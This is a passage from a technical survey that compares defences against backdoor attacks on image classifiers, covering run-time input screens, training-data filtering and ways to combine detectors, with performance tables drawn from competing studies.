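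Both methods examine many images together, which makes a small shift easier to see than in one image. The user learns which images are suspicious and which class they belong to, and can then look for the trigger or trace who supplied the images. A run-time screen cannot do this until an attack happens. However, both methods depend on latent separability, meaning that the model's internal features must differ enough between poisoned and clean images to tell them apart.

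Some run-time detectors can also clean training data. Hou and colleagues trained models on poisoned CIFAR-10 data from three attacks and used IBD-PSC to find the poisoned images. It found all of them with almost no false alarms, and models retrained on the remaining images had an attack success rate below 0.5%.

### Two comparisons by developers of competing methods

Jebreel and colleagues tested three of these defences on CIFAR-10 alongside their layer-wise method, which had an average true positive rate of about 98% and a false positive rate of about 1%.

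| Defence | Average TPR | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 44.35% | 12.32% |
| Activation clustering | 96.94% | 31.83% |
| SCAn | 79.88% | 1.60% |

Activation clustering caught nearly every triggered input but would also have blocked almost a third of clean ones. The false alarms may occur because splitting a class into two groups puts many clean images in the suspicious group when the real difference is small. SCAn raised few false alarms but missed one triggered input in five. The choice of layer may explain part of both methods' disadvantage, as with two rival detectors on traffic signs.

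The PRISM study by Xu and colleagues measured how often 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded against each defence. With PRISM, they succeeded less than 1% of the time. Besides SCALE-UP and TeCo, the comparison includes REFINE, which learns a change to apply to every input so that triggers stop working. REFINE does not flag any inputs, so the user never learns that an attack took place.

| Defence | Average ASR | Loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) | ASR of BadNets | ASR of WaNet |
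|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | 37.5% | 8.3 | 0.2% | 89.2% |
| TeCo | 29.5% | 5.7 | 26.4% | 99.0% |
| REFINE | 14.3% | 5.1 | 1.7% | 2.2% |

The averages include attacks that a defence stopped almost completely and others that it barely affected. With REFINE, the ASR averaged about 3% for the nine attacks that alter images, but was 30% and 100% for the two clean-image attacks. SCALE-UP and TeCo also failed completely against the stronger clean-image attack, which comes from the same group as PRISM. An ordinary feature of the picture, such as cloudy weather, can survive many changes to the image, just as the features of a clean class can.

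Each of these tables comes from the developers of a competing method, who have more reason to find good settings for their own method than for the others. The two studies also differ in the attacks, the clean data available and the measure of success, so a TPR from one cannot be compared directly with an ASR from the other. Neither study includes NTD, so they do not show whether it would do better or worse than the methods they tested.

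Other tests of the same defences suggest that the settings matter a great deal. STRIP's AUC against IAD on CIFAR-10 was 28% in the TeCo paper and 96% in the IBD-PSC paper, although both used similar networks. An AUC of 28% means triggered inputs usually had higher entropy than clean ones, the opposite of the pattern STRIP relies on. TeCo's AUC against WaNet was about 92% in both papers, but almost every WaNet attack got past it in the PRISM study. Clean accuracy did not fall in that test, so TeCo's threshold was probably so high that it flagged almost nothing.

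### Choosing a defence

The table compares the defences by what they require and what they provide. "Comparison with a reference model" means NTD, and "comparison inside the model" means detectors such as the layer-wise method, Beatrix and TED++.

| Defence | Access to the suspect model | Clean data | Cost per input | Triggers it suits | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference model | Predicted class | A few labelled samples per class | One run of the reference model | Most kinds, if the source and target classes look different | The input does not fit its predicted class |
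| Comparison inside the model | Activations | Labelled samples | Little for most, more for ranks in many layers | Those that leave unusual features | The input's features are unusual for its predicted class |
| STRIP | Class probabilities | Unlabelled images | 10 to 100 predictions | Fixed triggers that work on every image | The prediction is unusually stable |
| TeCo | Predicted class | None, but useful for the threshold | Up to 75 predictions | Many kinds, with mixed results | The prediction reacts unevenly to damage |
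| IBD-PSC | Weights | About 100 samples | Five predictions | Many kinds | The prediction survives changes to the model |
| TrojanDec | Feature vectors | None | Hundreds of runs of the encoder | Patches | The trigger's rough location, and a repaired image |
| BackdoorIDS | Feature vectors | None | About 190 runs of the encoder | Patches and blended triggers | The features jump as the image disappears |
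| Neural Cleanse | Full | Labelled samples | None, after one search per class | Small fixed triggers | The target class and an approximate trigger |
| MIST | Activations of the old and new versions | The original training set and a clean test set | None, after training 15 pairs of models | Many kinds | An update is suspicious |
| Activation clustering and SCAn | Activations, and the training data | None for activation clustering, some for SCAn | None, after examining the training set | Those that form a separate group | Which training images are suspicious |

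A user who sees only the model's predictions has few options. If the user has a few labelled samples per class and a good reference model, NTD is a sensible choice because it needs little computation and does not depend on how strong the trigger is. If the user has no clean samples, PRISM is the better option for classes that a public vision-language model can recognise. TeCo can be used for more specialised tasks, but it will probably make many errors unless the user can find some clean images to set the threshold.

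Someone who has downloaded the whole model can also compare features inside it or use IBD-PSC. Comparing features layer by layer takes less computation but needs labelled samples of every class, whereas IBD-PSC worked with 100 images in total. If the clean images have no labels but the model gives class probabilities, STRIP is easy to set up and good at catching simple triggers. Given its results against newer attacks, it should not be the only protection for an important system. For encoder users who have no clean images, TrojanDec raises far fewer false alarms than BackdoorIDS but may miss triggers spread over the whole image.

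Anyone who has the training data should filter it first, because screening inputs at inference time leaves the backdoor in the model. A company that trains its own model and updates it regularly should keep every trusted version, so that it can use MIST to check each update against one before deploying it.

### Combining defences

Inspection and screening complement each other because they act at different times and use different evidence. Neural Cleanse might identify "administrator" as the probable target class. The company could then set a stricter threshold for that class and run a slow second check only on inputs that the model assigns to it. If inspection finds nothing, the company should still screen inputs, because the model may have a backdoor whose trigger inspection cannot reconstruct.

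Combining two screens is less straightforward. Suppose feature comparison has a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1% and a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 2%, and STRIP performs as it did in Jebreel and colleagues' tests. If the two methods' errors are independent, there are two simple ways to combine the screens.

| Rule | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Feature comparison alone | 1% | 2% |
| Stop the input if either screen flags it | 13% | 1% |
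| Stop the input only if both screens flag it | 0.1% | 57% |

Neither combination is attractive here. Under the first rule, the company stops 13 times as many honest employees to catch one more attacker in a hundred. The second rule causes very few false alarms but lets in more than half of the attackers. A second screen is useful only if it is nearly as good as the first or catches attacks that the first tends to miss. STRIP could catch such attacks when the trigger is a simple patch and the source and target classes look alike, since its score does not depend on how similar the classes are.

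A screen can also supply evidence for other defences. Once it has flagged several inputs, a person can check them for a common feature, such as the same glasses. The company then has real examples of the trigger, which the other methods lacked. It can use them to search the training data for similar images, or to test whether a repaired model still responds to the trigger before the model goes back into use.
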